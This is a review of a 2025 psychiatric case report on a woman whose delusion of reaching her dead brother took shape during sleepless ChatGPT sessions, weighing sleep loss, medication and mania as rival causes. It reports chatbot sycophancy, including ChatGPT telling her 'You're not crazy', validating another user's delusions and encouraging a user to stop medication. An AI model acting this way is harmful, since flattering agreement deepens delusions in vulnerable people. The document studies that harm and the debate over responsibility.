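# "You're Not Crazy": the 2025 case report of new-onset AI-associated psychosis by Joseph Pierre and colleagues

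## Background and the patient's two episodes

*You're Not Crazy* (2025), by Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, is a clinical case report about a 26-year-old woman, "Ms. A", who came to believe during long sessions with ChatGPT that she could communicate with her dead brother. The authors, four psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), had her chat logs, so they could compare what she came to believe with what she typed and how the chatbot replied.

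Psychosis is a state in which a person loses contact with reality, through delusions, hallucinations or disorganised thought. It is a set of symptoms with many possible causes, including schizophrenia, drugs, poisoning and severe lack of sleep. A delusion is a firmly held false belief. The standard American diagnostic manual, as quoted in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, requires that the belief be "not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". Mania is a period of abnormally raised energy and activity, with little sleep and racing thoughts, and it can include psychosis.

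Sycophancy in a chatbot is a tendency to agree with and flatter the user regardless of the truth. It arises largely from training, because developers tune chatbots on feedback from users, who tend to reward agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said it was rolling back an update to its GPT-4o model because the update was too flattering. Ms. A used GPT-4o in her first episode.

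The worry that chatbots might feed delusions predates the known cases. In August 2023 Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, raised the possibility in an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. According to the summary in *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025), he thought that talking to a chatbot creates dissonance because it feels like talking to a person, yet the user knows it is a machine. He believed this dissonance could set off psychosis in predisposed people, especially when the chatbot confirmed far-fetched ideas. He had no patients to describe, so he made up examples, such as a user who believes that a foreign intelligence agency is spying on him through the chatbot. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he describes his original concern as a "gut feeling".

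Press accounts resembling his examples appeared in the spring and summer of 2025. In May, Miles Klee of *Rolling Stone* described a man who began by organising his daily schedule with ChatGPT and within four or five weeks was crying over messages that called him a "spiral starchild" (reprinted in FlowingData, 2025). In June, Kashmir Hill of *The New York Times* wrote about Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant who had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice. Then, according to The Star's *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025), he asked it about the theory that the world is a computer simulation. Hill wrote that Torres had no history of mental illness that might cause a break with reality (extracted in Longreads, 2025). That wording does not rule out other conditions, and according to Dolan's summary of the same story, ChatGPT encouraged him to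 abandon medication.

In July, The Wall Street Journal's *He Had Dangerous Delusions. ChatGPT Admitted It Made Them Worse* (2025) described Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old man on the autism spectrum with no previous diagnosis of mental illness. Irwin became convinced that he had made a breakthrough on faster-than-light travel, and hospitals admitted him twice in May for manic episodes. When he wrote that he hoped he wasn't crazy, ChatGPT replied that crazy people don't stop to ask. Futurism's *People Are Being Involuntarily Committed, Jailed After Spiraling Into "ChatGPT Psychosis"* (2025) described a woman with bipolar disorder and a man with schizophrenia who had been ill for years and stopped taking their medication after they began talking with a chatbot. It also described two men whom it presented as having no history of mental illness. Joseph Pierre, later the lead author of the UCSF report,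 reviewed details of the cases for Futurism, agreed that they looked like delusional psychosis, and said he had seen similar patients.

The stories could not show whether chatbots had induced psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well, or had worsened an illness that was already present or developing. Journalists mostly relied on what patients and relatives told them. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review from 2026, points out that most reported cases include no structured psychiatric assessment, so a new illness and an undiagnosed old one can look the same. For this reason, Østergaard had asked clinicians for case reports in 2025.

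### The report and its claim to be among the first

Pierre is a professor of psychiatry at UCSF. According to López González, in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, Pierre's co-author Govind Raghavan is also a psychiatrist there, and Ben Gaeta and Karthik Sarma were psychiatry residents. Their three-page report is in the October–December 2025 issue of *Innovations in Clinical Neuroscience*, a peer-reviewed journal. The editors released it ahead of the issue because the topic was timely, and it was public by 13 December, when the news site PsyPost summarized it.

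The report declares no funding or conflicts of interest. But MedPage Today's news story on the case, which Awesome Capital's *You're Not Crazy* (2025) reprints, lists Sarma as having a relationship with OpenAI and two other companies, without describing it.

Pierre and colleagues use the term "AI-associated psychosis", while the press usually says "AI psychosis". Neither is a formal diagnosis. Sarma told López González that they chose their term because nobody yet knows how the chatbot use and the psychosis are related.

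Pierre and colleagues describe their report as "among the first of its kind" and name one predecessor. Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk (2025), in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, described a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who arrived at an emergency department believing that his neighbour was poisoning him. After consulting ChatGPT about removing chloride from his diet, he had replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. His blood bromide was more than two hundred times the top of the normal range. As the doctors cleared it, his paranoia and hallucinations faded, and two weeks after discharge he remained stable without antipsychotic medicine. That report came out on 5 August 2025, months before the UCSF one, but it describes psychosis caused by bromide poisoning. ChatGPT apparently gave the man bad information, though the doctors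 never saw the conversation. Nothing in their account suggests that the chatbot encouraged a delusion.

With that case set aside, "among the first" holds up well. UCSF's publicity calls Ms. A's "likely the first" clinically described case in a peer-reviewed journal, but that is harder to be sure of because other doctors were writing up patients at the same time. Caldwell and Ho (2025), in *Machine madness*, reported a case in which AI psychosis occurred together with substance-induced psychosis. They submitted it in August, and it was published on 30 December. Any priority also applies only to publication. By late December Keith Sakata, another UCSF psychiatrist, had treated twelve hospitalised patients for what The Wall Street Journal's *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Say Doctors* calls AI-induced psychosis.

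### Ms. A before the first episode

Ms. A was a medical professional. Her chart listed major depressive disorder, generalised anxiety disorder and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). She took 150 mg a day of venlafaxine, an antidepressant also prescribed for anxiety, and 40 mg a day of methylphenidate, a standard stimulant treatment for ADHD best known as Ritalin. Both are ordinary adult doses. Her mother had generalised anxiety disorder, and her maternal grandfather had obsessive-compulsive disorder. The report mentions no family history of psychosis.

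The patient had three psychiatric diagnoses and was taking medicine for them, but she had never had psychosis or mania before, which is why the report's title calls her psychosis "new-onset". Some retellings get this background wrong, including ICANotes' *AI Sycophancy & ChatGPT Psychosis*, a guide for clinicians from a vendor of medical-records software, which describes her as having "no prior psychiatric history".

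She told her doctors that she had worked extensively, as a student and in her job, with large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn patterns from huge amounts of text and predict the next word. She had also worked with active appearance models, an older computer-vision technique for fitting a statistical template to images, typically of faces. She had never used a chatbot. The report describes her as having a firm understanding of how such systems work, though this seems to be based on her own account.

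Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier.

### The sleepless night

The first episode began after a stretch on call left Ms. A with a "36-hour sleep deficit". While still short of sleep, she opened GPT-4o for the first time. Many of her queries were mundane, but she also wanted to know if her brother had made an AI copy of himself before he died. She wrote of being "supposed to find" this copy, which would let her "talk to him again".

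Pierre told Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that the patient had not believed she could reach her brother before she used the chatbot. He wrote that the idea arose during the night of immersive use and that "there was no precursor". The published account is consistent with this, but it shows that she raised the subject herself. She first asked about a digital trace, apparently out of curiosity, which a grieving sister of a software engineer could sanely do, and only later became convinced.

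It grew over a second night without sleep, in a longer and more emotional session. She pressed ChatGPT to "unlock" information about her brother and gave it more and more details about him. In one prompt, she asked it to help her talk to him again, and then to "use magical realism energy to unlock what I'm supposed to find". Magical realism is a style of fiction in which supernatural things happen in an otherwise ordinary world. As far as the report shows, Ms. A did not mean the prompt as a game. Pierre and colleagues note elsewhere in the report that chatbots mirror the content and manner of what the user types. A prompt in this style could therefore lead the chatbot to answer in the same style.

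ChatGPT showed some resistance in its early replies. It told Ms. A that nobody could do a "full consciousness download" of her brother, and that a chatbot was no substitute for the man himself. Both statements are correct, and a reader who stopped reading there would think the chatbot had handled the request reasonably well.

In the same conversation, ChatGPT gave Ms. A a long list of "digital footprints" from her brother's earlier presence online. It is unclear from the report how many of them were genuine. ChatGPT also described "digital resurrection tools" that were "emerging in real life", with which she could build an AI that sounded like him and spoke to her in a "real-feeling" way. Companies do sell similar tools, called "griefbots", which imitate a dead person using the messages and recordings they left. But the bereaved commission a griefbot after a death, whereas Ms. A was becoming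 convinced that her brother had made a digital persona himself before he died, and that it was waiting for her. The published excerpts don't show ChatGPT explaining this difference to her, and its talk of resurrection tools would have made the two ideas easy to confuse.

As her conviction grew, the chatbot sent the lines that gave the report its title: "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." The message also described a door that hadn't locked and was "just waiting for you to knock again in the right rhythm". By this point the chatbot had adopted her imagery of unlocking and hidden things. The report does not include what she had typed just before, so it is unclear whether she had expressed doubt about her sanity or the chatbot raised the subject unprompted.

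Pierre and colleagues read extensive logs, but they quote only about forty of ChatGPT's words from this first episode, and they chose which words to include and in what order. According to Live Science, the replies became more affirming as the night went on, which fits the sequence in the case report. An outside reader cannot check how often the warnings recurred or how much of the night was spent on other subjects.

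### The first admission

Several hours after that message, Ms. A was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and disorganised. Her speech was pressured (fast and hard to interrupt), and she showed flight of ideas, jumping rapidly from one thought to the next. Both are typical of mania. She believed she could communicate with her brother and that ChatGPT was testing her.

The hospital doctors stopped the methylphenidate and gradually reduced the venlafaxine. This is a usual precaution when mania is possible, because stimulants and antidepressants can both make it worse. They tried the antipsychotics aripiprazole, paliperidone and cariprazine in turn. She improved on cariprazine at a starting dose of 1.5 mg a day, with clonazepam, a sedative, at bedtime as needed for sleep. Her delusions resolved completely, and she went home after seven days.

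Her discharge diagnosis was "unspecified psychosis", with "rule out" bipolar disorder. In American medical notes, "rule out" marks a condition that the doctors still suspect and want investigated. Bipolar disorder, in which episodes of mania or a milder form of it usually alternate with depression, was therefore still a possibility when she left. Looking back over both admissions, Pierre and colleagues thought her case fitted either manic psychosis or brief psychotic disorder, a diagnosis for psychosis that clears within a month.

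### The second episode

After Ms. A left the hospital, her outpatient psychiatrist stopped the cariprazine and restarted venlafaxine and methylphenidate, returning her treatment more or less to what it had been before. According to the report's abstract, Ms. A stopped the antipsychotic herself, and Live Science repeats that version, but the fuller case description attributes the decision to her psychiatrist. The fuller description is probably more reliable. The difference matters because the abstract alone could suggest that she dropped her treatment against advice.

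She also went back to ChatGPT, named it "Alfred" after Batman's butler, and instructed it to do "internal family systems cognitive behavioral therapy". The phrase combines two separate kinds of psychotherapy, one that treats the mind as a family of inner parts and another that works on unhelpful thoughts and habits. She had long conversations with the chatbot about a developing relationship, "to see if the boy liked me". Dolan (2025), in *Harrowing case report details a psychotic "resurrection" delusion*, takes the relationship to be with the program, but the quoted words more naturally refer to a young man.

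By then her account had switched automatically to GPT-5, OpenAI's next model, which she found "much harder to manipulate". The phrase is odd, since her doctors describe a chatbot leading her on. It suggests that she thought she had at least partly steered the earlier conversations.

Three months after the first episode, she lost sleep again because of air travel, and the delusion about her brother returned. She also came to believe that ChatGPT, which she had felt was testing her in the first episode, was "phishing" her (tricking her into giving up private information) and taking over her phone. The chat logs seem to have differed from those of the first episode, since Pierre and colleagues judged that these delusions arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT.

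She returned to hospital, responded to cariprazine again, and left after three days with no persistent delusions. She told her doctors that she had long been inclined to "magical thinking", the sense that thoughts, signs or rituals can affect events they have no physical connection to. She said she planned to use ChatGPT only for work.

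## Whether the chatbot caused the psychosis

Pierre and colleagues argue both sides and leave the question open. Their evidence for a causal role is the chat log from the first episode, in which ChatGPT's replies depended on what Ms. A typed, took up her theme and added to it. This differs from many ideas of reference, a symptom long familiar to psychiatrists in which patients are convinced that ordinary events carry a personal message. A patient may believe that a newsreader is speaking to her through the television, but the newsreader reads the same script whoever is watching. Pierre and colleagues therefore conclude that the chatbot was "not merely a passive object" of Ms. A's delusions and "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role" in forming them.

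They also suggest how this could happen. People tend to treat chatbots as if they were human, a tendency known as the ELIZA effect after a chatbot from the 1960s. A sycophantic chatbot then agrees with whatever the user believes. In theory, they write, this could worsen an existing delusion, turn odd beliefs into a full delusion, or even induce a delusion in someone with no clear proneness to psychosis. Given her magical thinking, Ms. A fits the second case better than the third.

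Pierre and colleagues list four confounders, or other factors that could explain the woman's psychosis: her mood disorder, the stimulant, her lack of sleep and her magical thinking. They add that ChatGPT played only a small part in her second episode, which supports a role "more coincidental than causal". They also note that delusions have long drawn on current technology, and cite a 2025 analysis by Burns and colleagues as evidence that technological themes have become common among recent patients. They allow that the press coverage may be a moral panic, or public alarm out of proportion to the threat.

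The points about technology and moral panic seem weak in this case. They could explain why chatbots turn up in so many delusions and news stories, but Ms. A's doctors had read the chatbot's replies to her. The confounders are a much more serious objection.

The chat log is good evidence that ChatGPT helped to shape Ms. A's delusion, but much weaker evidence about whether she would have become psychotic that week anyway, perhaps with a delusion about something else. The psychiatrist John Torous and his colleagues sort cases by whether AI was the catalyst, amplifier, co-author or object of the delusion, according to Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026). In those terms, ChatGPT looks like a co-author in the first episode and, once Ms. A believed it was phishing her, an object in the second. It is disputed whether ChatGPT was ever a catalyst.

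### How plausible the other explanations are

In The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI pointed to Ms. A's magical thinking, her antidepressant and stimulant, and her long stretches without sleep. The company has an obvious interest in explanations other than its chatbot, but all of these details come from the case report. The antidepressant, venlafaxine, is not among the four factors that Pierre and colleagues list. Cohort studies, which follow large groups of patients over time, give more reason to suspect venlafaxine than the stimulant, methylphenidate.

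Sleep loss is the most obvious other possible cause. *Severe Sleep Deprivation Causes Hallucinations and a Gradual Progression Toward Psychosis* (Waters, Chiu and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 21 studies in which a total of 760 healthy people went without sleep for one to eleven nights. Symptoms appeared in an almost fixed order. Distorted perception and anxiety began within 24 to 48 hours, complex hallucinations and disordered thinking after 48 to 90 hours, and delusions after 72 hours. The only study that found no changes in perception involved medical interns who had slept a little during a 32-hour stretch.

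The case report does not give Ms. A's total hours awake. If she did not sleep between her "36-hour sleep deficit" and the next sleepless night, she had probably been awake for over two days when she reached hospital. On this timetable, that is long enough for disordered thinking but usually too short for delusions. López González writes of "several sleepless days", which would bring her closer to the point when delusions usually appear. The volunteers were healthy, and nearly nine in ten were men. Someone with a mood disorder who was taking a stimulant might well deteriorate faster.

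It is also unclear why she stayed awake on the second night. Her job explains the original sleep deficit, but the conversation may have kept her up afterwards. If so, using the chatbot caused some of the sleep loss, and treating sleep loss only as a rival explanation for the psychosis would understate the chatbot's part. She may instead have already been manic and felt little need for sleep.

It is reasonable to suspect methylphenidate because it raises dopamine, a brain chemical that researchers also connect with psychotic symptoms. Hollis, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Methylphenidate and the risk of psychosis in adolescents and young adults*, studied 23,898 people in Sweden who started the drug between the ages of 12 and 30. They compared hospital visits for psychosis in the twelve weeks before and after each person's first prescription. Among people with no history of psychosis, the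 rate afterwards was 1.04 times the rate before (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.34). However, such visits were already about twice as frequent just before treatment as they had been a year earlier, and this raised baseline could hide a small effect.

Rare reactions to stimulants do seem to occur. Hollis and colleagues cite a US Food and Drug Administration review of 49 stimulant trials in children, which counted 11 events of psychosis or mania among 5,717 participants and none on placebo. Over the longer term, *Methylphenidate Treatment and Risk of Psychotic Disorder* (Healy, O'Hare and colleagues, 2026) found no overall link between methylphenidate and later psychotic disorder in Finns diagnosed with ADHD before the age of 18. But people with the diagnosis had 3.83 times the odds of later psychosis unrelated to mania or depression, before any adjustment for other differences. Ms. A's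 ADHD may therefore have mattered more than its treatment.

The figures for venlafaxine are less reassuring. Patel, Reiss and colleagues (2015), in *Do antidepressants increase the risk of mania and bipolar disorder*, followed 21,012 people in south London with depression. Patients who had taken venlafaxine were later diagnosed with mania or bipolar disorder at 1.35 times the rate of those who had not, after adjustment for age, sex and other antidepressants. Karageorgiou, Michopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Pharmacological Predictors of Antidepressant-Associated Mania/Hypomania*, studied 134,353 Greek patients starting an antidepressant. Only 0.7% switched to mania, but the risk with venlafaxine was 1.74 times the risk with escitalopram. Younger women had a higher risk than other patients.

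Neither study shows that venlafaxine causes mania. British guidelines recommend it as a second-line treatment, so patients who take it have usually tried another drug without success, and their depression may have been bipolar disorder all along. *Antidepressant Use and Risk of Manic Episodes in Children and Adolescents* (Virtanen, Lagerberg and colleagues, 2023), a study of 43,677 children and adolescents with depression, found no more mania over twelve weeks among those who took antidepressants than among those who did not.

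Each of these studies examines only one factor, so none shows what two sleepless nights do to someone already taking both drugs.

### Mania or a brief psychosis

The two diagnoses that Pierre and colleagues favour differ in how much of the psychosis the chatbot might account for. Doctors are supposed to diagnose brief psychotic disorder only when a mood disorder, a drug or another illness does not explain the symptoms better. This diagnosis does not imply a lifelong condition, so it leaves more to be explained by the events of that week.

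Ms. A's pressured speech and flight of ideas suggest manic psychosis, which would make bipolar disorder more likely. According to Patel and colleagues, about half of people with bipolar disorder have depression as their first episode. In their cohort, mania appeared most often between the ages of 26 and 35, and Ms. A was 26. If she has bipolar disorder, ChatGPT may have brought forward or worsened an episode that was likely to happen at some point.

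Heavy chatbot use could also have been an early sign of mania, since people who are becoming manic often start new projects and write or talk at great length. Many of Ms. A's queries were mundane, which is slight evidence against this. Even if she was manic, the chatbot could have contributed. Pierre and colleagues attribute the psychosis partly to "behavioral activation", a rise in energy and drive, citing a paper by Østergaard on how chatbots might contribute to mania.

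Her response to cariprazine does not show which diagnosis is correct, because doctors prescribe the drug for both mania and schizophrenia. Later episodes would be more informative, especially a manic episode when she was not using a chatbot, but the published account ends with her second discharge.

### Comparing the two episodes

| Factor | First episode | Second episode |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulant | Methylphenidate, 40 mg a day | Methylphenidate again, after a break in hospital |
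| Antidepressant | Venlafaxine, 150 mg a day | Venlafaxine again, after a taper in hospital |
| Sleep loss | "36-hour sleep deficit", then another sleepless night | A period of limited sleep during air travel |
| Chatbot use | First ever use, with GPT-4o, through a sleepless night | Extensive conversations after discharge, later with GPT-5 |
| Chatbot encouragement | Clear in the log, after some early warnings | Little, in the authors' judgement |
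| Antipsychotic before onset | None listed | Cariprazine, stopped after discharge |

Doctors who suspect that a drug caused a reaction can stop the drug to see whether the reaction fades, and sometimes restart it to see whether the reaction returns. This works only if they change one thing at a time. During Ms. A's first admission, her doctors changed all her medicines, and she presumably also slept more and used ChatGPT less. Any of these changes could have helped, so her recovery does not show what made her ill.

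Several things also changed at once before the relapse. She was back on both drugs, had stopped the antipsychotic, was sleeping too little, and had resumed using the chatbot, which was by then a different model. The chatbot did not encourage her delusions in the second episode, but its encouragement may still have mattered in the first, because a delusion, once formed, can return in a later episode without encouragement. The relapse is therefore weaker evidence against the chatbot's role than the paper's discussion suggests.

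Sleep loss came just before both episodes, and its timing fits the two onsets better than that of any other factor in the table. This evidence is only suggestive, because "You're Not Crazy" gives no dates for her return to the drugs or to the chatbot.

The abstract makes the relapse look like further evidence that the chatbot was to blame, but in the discussion Pierre and colleagues use it as a reason for doubt. They write in the abstract that the patient's psychosis recurred after she stopped the antipsychotic, restarted stimulants and "continued immersive use of AI chatbots". They don't mention there that she had lost sleep before the relapse or that she had gone back on venlafaxine. In the discussion, they say that the chatbot did little to encourage the second set of delusions. Both statements can be true, since a person can spend hours with a chatbot that does not encourage a delusion.

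### When the belief began

If Ms. A already believed that her brother had left something for her, ChatGPT could have strengthened that belief but not created it. The phrase "supposed to find" implies that somebody meant her to find something, which goes beyond curiosity about what her dead brother had left online. That doesn't fit well with Pierre's "no precursor" statement to Live Science.

It is hard to tell when she wrote those words. Pierre and colleagues quote them, along with "talk to him again", when they describe her first use of the chatbot. Live Science quotes both phrases as part of the "magical realism energy" prompt, which it says she sent during the later sleepless night. If the case report took them from that prompt, the idea that something was waiting for her may have developed between the two sessions, possibly with ChatGPT's help. Even then, in Live Science's account, she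 sent the prompt, and so already had the idea, before ChatGPT mentioned resurrection tools or told her she wasn't crazy. What ChatGPT wrote in the earlier session is not public.

The log cannot rule out a precursor. Ms. A had never used a chatbot before, so the log begins with her first prompt and contains nothing about what she was thinking the day before. Pierre must have relied on what she or other people remembered about that.

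Chat logs are far better than memory for establishing what happened during the conversations. A patient recovering from psychosis may forget what she typed or remember a guarded answer as a promise. A log preserves the wording and order of the messages, including warnings that a patient or an angry relative might leave out. The log in this case does not record how the patient behaved between messages or whether she believed everything she typed. A claim about cause also depends on how she would have fared if ChatGPT had kept to its early warnings, which the log cannot show. The published excerpts have no timestamps or message counts, so outside readers cannot tell when she went from asking questions to being convinced.

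### How psychiatrists judged the case

The outside psychiatrists who commented for Live Science were cautious about blaming the chatbot. Paul Appelbaum of Columbia University thought it could be hard to tell in a single case whether a chatbot had triggered an episode or amplified one that was already emerging. He recommended careful timelines and history-taking. Akanksha Dadlani of Stanford University said that a retrospective case report can establish only correlation, and that a firm answer would require following patients over time. She thought chatbots might be a new medium for expressing psychosis rather than a new mechanism of illness.

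Amandeep Jutla, also at Columbia, gave the chatbot a larger role. He thought it was unlikely to be the sole cause, but said that its replies appeared to reinforce Ms. A's emerging delusions and might have contributed to them. He said a chatbot has "no epistemic independence", meaning that it has no grasp of reality of its own to check the user's ideas against. In *AI literacy is a deflection of responsibility*, a letter to the journal about the case, Jutla (2026) wrote that features of chatbots "could encourage or exacerbate" delusional thinking.

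Doctors sometimes infer a cause from one patient, as they did in the bromide case, where they could measure the poison and remove it. Nobody can measure exposure to a chatbot in that way, and Ms. A's doctors had no reason to remove only the chatbot.

Sarma told López González that chatbot use and psychosis could be related in three ways. Heavy chatbot use could be a symptom of psychosis, just as one of his patients takes a lot of showers when becoming manic, although the showers do not cause the mania. Chatbot use could trigger psychosis in someone who would otherwise never have had it. Or it could make a predisposed person ill sooner or make the illness more severe. The published facts about Ms. A fit this last possibility best, given her risk factors and the content of the log, but they do not exclude the others.

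By autumn 2026 Sarma thought a chatbot was unlikely to trigger psychosis or mania in someone without any risk factors or underlying vulnerability, "but we don't know for sure". The subheading of his interview in UCSF Magazine, *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, gives a firmer answer, "Probably not". His view leaves Ms. A's case open, because she had several risk factors. Psychosis often starts when a triggering event meets an underlying vulnerability, as the chair of psychiatry at the University of Michigan points out in Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis*, so finding a vulnerability does not rule out a trigger.

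Pierre went further in August 2025, when he told Yang and Young, in *What to know about AI psychosis and the effect of AI chatbots*, that there was evidence both that chatbots can worsen existing illness and that they can create psychosis in people without any significant history. He thought worsening was probably much more common. He also spoke of "a kind of dose effect", because affected users had typically spent hours on end with a chatbot. More harm at higher doses is good evidence that a drug is the cause, but the pattern is weaker evidence here because an emerging mania could itself lead to long sessions.

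After the case report came out, Pierre told MedPage Today, in a story reprinted by Awesome Capital, that psychosis can arise "in the setting of chatbot use" in people with no previous history of it. That is true of Ms. A, but "in the setting of" means only that the psychosis and the chatbot use occurred together, and a person with no history of psychosis may still be vulnerable to it. In the same interview, Pierre said one of the biggest remaining mysteries is how many people with no previous mental illness or other risk factors are affected.

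Pierre put his best argument to The Wall Street Journal as a question: why would a person "just happen to coincidentally" become psychotic while using a chatbot? Some such coincidences are certain among more than 800 million weekly users, but they are less likely for any one patient. In the London cohort that Patel and colleagues followed, roughly one in eighty people with depression aged 26 to 35 received a diagnosis of mania or bipolar disorder each year, or about one in 4,000 in any given week. It would be remarkable if Ms. A's first episode fell by chance in the week she first opened a chatbot. But she was already badly short of sleep when she opened it, and the sleep loss explains the timing at least as well as the chatbot does.

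## The proposed warning signs and the dispute over responsibility

Pierre and colleagues propose a mechanism that begins with the ELIZA effect. Someone who treats ChatGPT as a person may grow attached to it, and because it is sycophantic, it is likely to agree with her. She may then come to prefer it to friends and relatives, who are more likely to tell her she is wrong. Pierre and colleagues think this lack of opposition could weaken her grip on reality when the subject is metaphysical. They call the effect "confirmation bias on steroids", an intensified form of the ordinary habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes.

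*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) also describes feedback loops between chatbots and their users' mental health. *Folie à deux* is an old psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share.

From this mechanism and from research on trust in AI, Pierre and colleagues derive two possible warning signs, immersion and deification.

### Immersion

Immersion is long, absorbing chatbot use that displaces sleep and human company. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* quotes Pierre as saying that affected users' immersion is often "to the exclusion of sleep or even eating".

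To show that people can come to prefer chatbots, the case report cites a survey but overstates its result, saying that up to a third of teenagers found chatbot conversations more satisfying than human ones. The survey, Robb and Mann's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), covered 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. Only 10% said conversations with AI companions were more satisfying than those with real-life friends, while 21% rated them about the same and 67% found them less satisfying. The one-third figure seems to come from adding the first two groups. Common Sense Media's press release, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), also adds them, but correctly describes the total as "as satisfying or more satisfying". Among teenagers who had used a companion, 80% spent more time with friends than with the chatbot, and 6% spent less.

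Pierre and colleagues also cite a survey of chatbot users who reported having a mental health condition, nearly half of whom said they used large language models for psychological support. But people can use a chatbot for support and still talk to their friends, and neither survey examined psychosis.

Ms. A's immersion is well documented. She spent a sleepless night talking to ChatGPT, and after her first discharge she used it as a therapist and confided in it about a relationship. But the published account does not describe how often she saw other people. She also apparently first used a chatbot only a day or two before her first hospitalization, which left little time for it to replace anyone. Her first episode therefore does not fit well with the part of the mechanism in which the user drifts away from people who would disagree with her, although one night alone with an agreeable chatbot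 might have a similar effect.

Long use by itself is a weak warning sign. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites critics who argue that researchers should not treat intensive ChatGPT use as a disorder without clear evidence of lost control, distress and harm to everyday functioning. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real-world chatbot conversations, the grading instructions state that "Extensive use does not equal dependency" and list distress or dysfunction when the chatbot is unavailable as the sign to look for instead.

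### Deification and AI literacy

Deification means treating a chatbot as a superhuman intelligence or god-like authority. Pierre and colleagues infer from three studies of how ordinary people regard AI that deification might be a risk factor.

In experiments for *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people in the United States to read a model's answer to a question, with its explanation, and estimate how likely the answer was to be correct. Participants tended to overestimate the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not improve the answers.

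For *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (2025), Colombatto, Birch and Fleming asked 410 American adults in the summer of 2024 which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. Participants then saw an answer that supposedly came from ChatGPT but actually came from earlier participants, and could change their own. Those who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent were much more likely to follow its advice, while those who thought it more capable of emotions were slightly less likely to. Pierre and colleagues use this result to support deification as a risk factor, but it fits poorly with their mechanism, which starts with people treating the machine as human. Perhaps people can become attached to a chatbot without trusting its answers about population.

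The third source, *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025), defines AI literacy as objective knowledge about AI, which most of its studies measured with a test. People who scored lower were generally keener to use AI, because they were more likely to find it magical and to feel awe at what it did. This finding comes closest to deification. However, low scorers also tended to rate AI as less capable than high scorers did, which is hard to reconcile with seeing it as a superhuman intelligence.

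None of this research involved psychosis, and trusting a chatbot on a quiz question is very different from treating it as a god. The case itself offers little evidence that Ms. A saw ChatGPT that way. She asked it to "unlock" information about her dead brother, as one might ask a medium, and believed that it was testing her. But she later named it after a butler and described its successor as "much harder to manipulate", which is hard to reconcile with seeing it as a god-like authority. When she believed that it was "phishing" her and had power over her phone, she was treating it as a fraudster rather than a god.

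The journal's summary of a video by Pierre mentions a broader sign, "attributing human or 'godlike' qualities to chatbots". Ms. A fits this sign better, since she gave the chatbot a name and asked it for therapy, but many healthy people fit it too. In the experiment by Colombatto and colleagues, 57% of participants thought there was at least some possibility that ChatGPT was conscious.

Pierre and colleagues suggest studying whether users could avoid immersion and deification through more sleep, "digital detoxes" and "enhanced AI literacy". But Ms. A had worked extensively with language models and reportedly already understood them well. Her case therefore does little to support AI literacy as a safeguard, though one case cannot show that such knowledge never helps, and she may have been too short of sleep to use it.

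### Jutla's objection

Jutla, the Columbia psychiatrist, wrote in his 2026 letter to the journal that developers chose a conversational interface despite decades of research, going back to ELIZA in the 1960s, on how strongly it suggests a mind on the other side. He gave Ms. A's experience as an example of how it persuades even people who know better.

He also blamed marketing. The term "AI" brings to mind fictional characters such as Data from *Star Trek*, ChatGPT has a logo like a mandala, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had compared talking to ChatGPT with talking to "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything". A user who trusts a chatbot as an oracle will keep using it and pay for a subscription. Jutla therefore saw deification as the "predictable outcome" of the companies' own decisions, not a misunderstanding. He worried that stressing AI literacy would move responsibility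 from developers to users. He thought this had already happened with gambling, where the industry steered policy and research towards individual problem gamblers and away from the practices that encourage them.

Research that Pierre and colleagues cite gives Jutla some support. Tully and colleagues advise companies to consider targeting people with lower AI literacy and to emphasise how magical AI seems, and they warn that demystifying it may reduce its appeal. In its summary of the study, *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), the American Marketing Association asks readers where marketers should draw the line between creating excitement and misleading consumers. This advice to marketers does not show what any chatbot company intended. Steyvers and colleagues offer a more practical reason to look at design. When they reworded the models' explanations to match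 the models' actual confidence, people became better at judging which answers to believe, without any training.

Jutla's point about the interface fits Ms. A's case better than his point about marketing. If she did not deify ChatGPT, advertising that encourages deification cannot explain much of what happened to her. A conversational program that feels like a person could have affected her however intelligent she thought it was.

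### Pierre's reply

In his published reply, Pierre agreed that users and companies both need to act. He said users should avoid immersion and deification, and companies should make chatbots less sycophantic, train them to detect signs of mental health problems and strengthen their warnings. He compared chatbots with tobacco and guns, where he thinks consumers and manufacturers should share responsibility for preventing harm.

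The comparison with smoking is imperfect because psychosis damages the judgement a user would need to notice her own immersion, whereas a smoker can weigh the risks before lighting a cigarette. Advice to users may work best before they become ill, or when relatives hear it. The University of British Columbia article *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, which is about compulsive use rather than psychosis, gives some support to both psychiatrists. The researchers found that chatbots' agreeableness and instant feedback contributed to addiction, and that building real-world relationships helped emotionally attached users the most.

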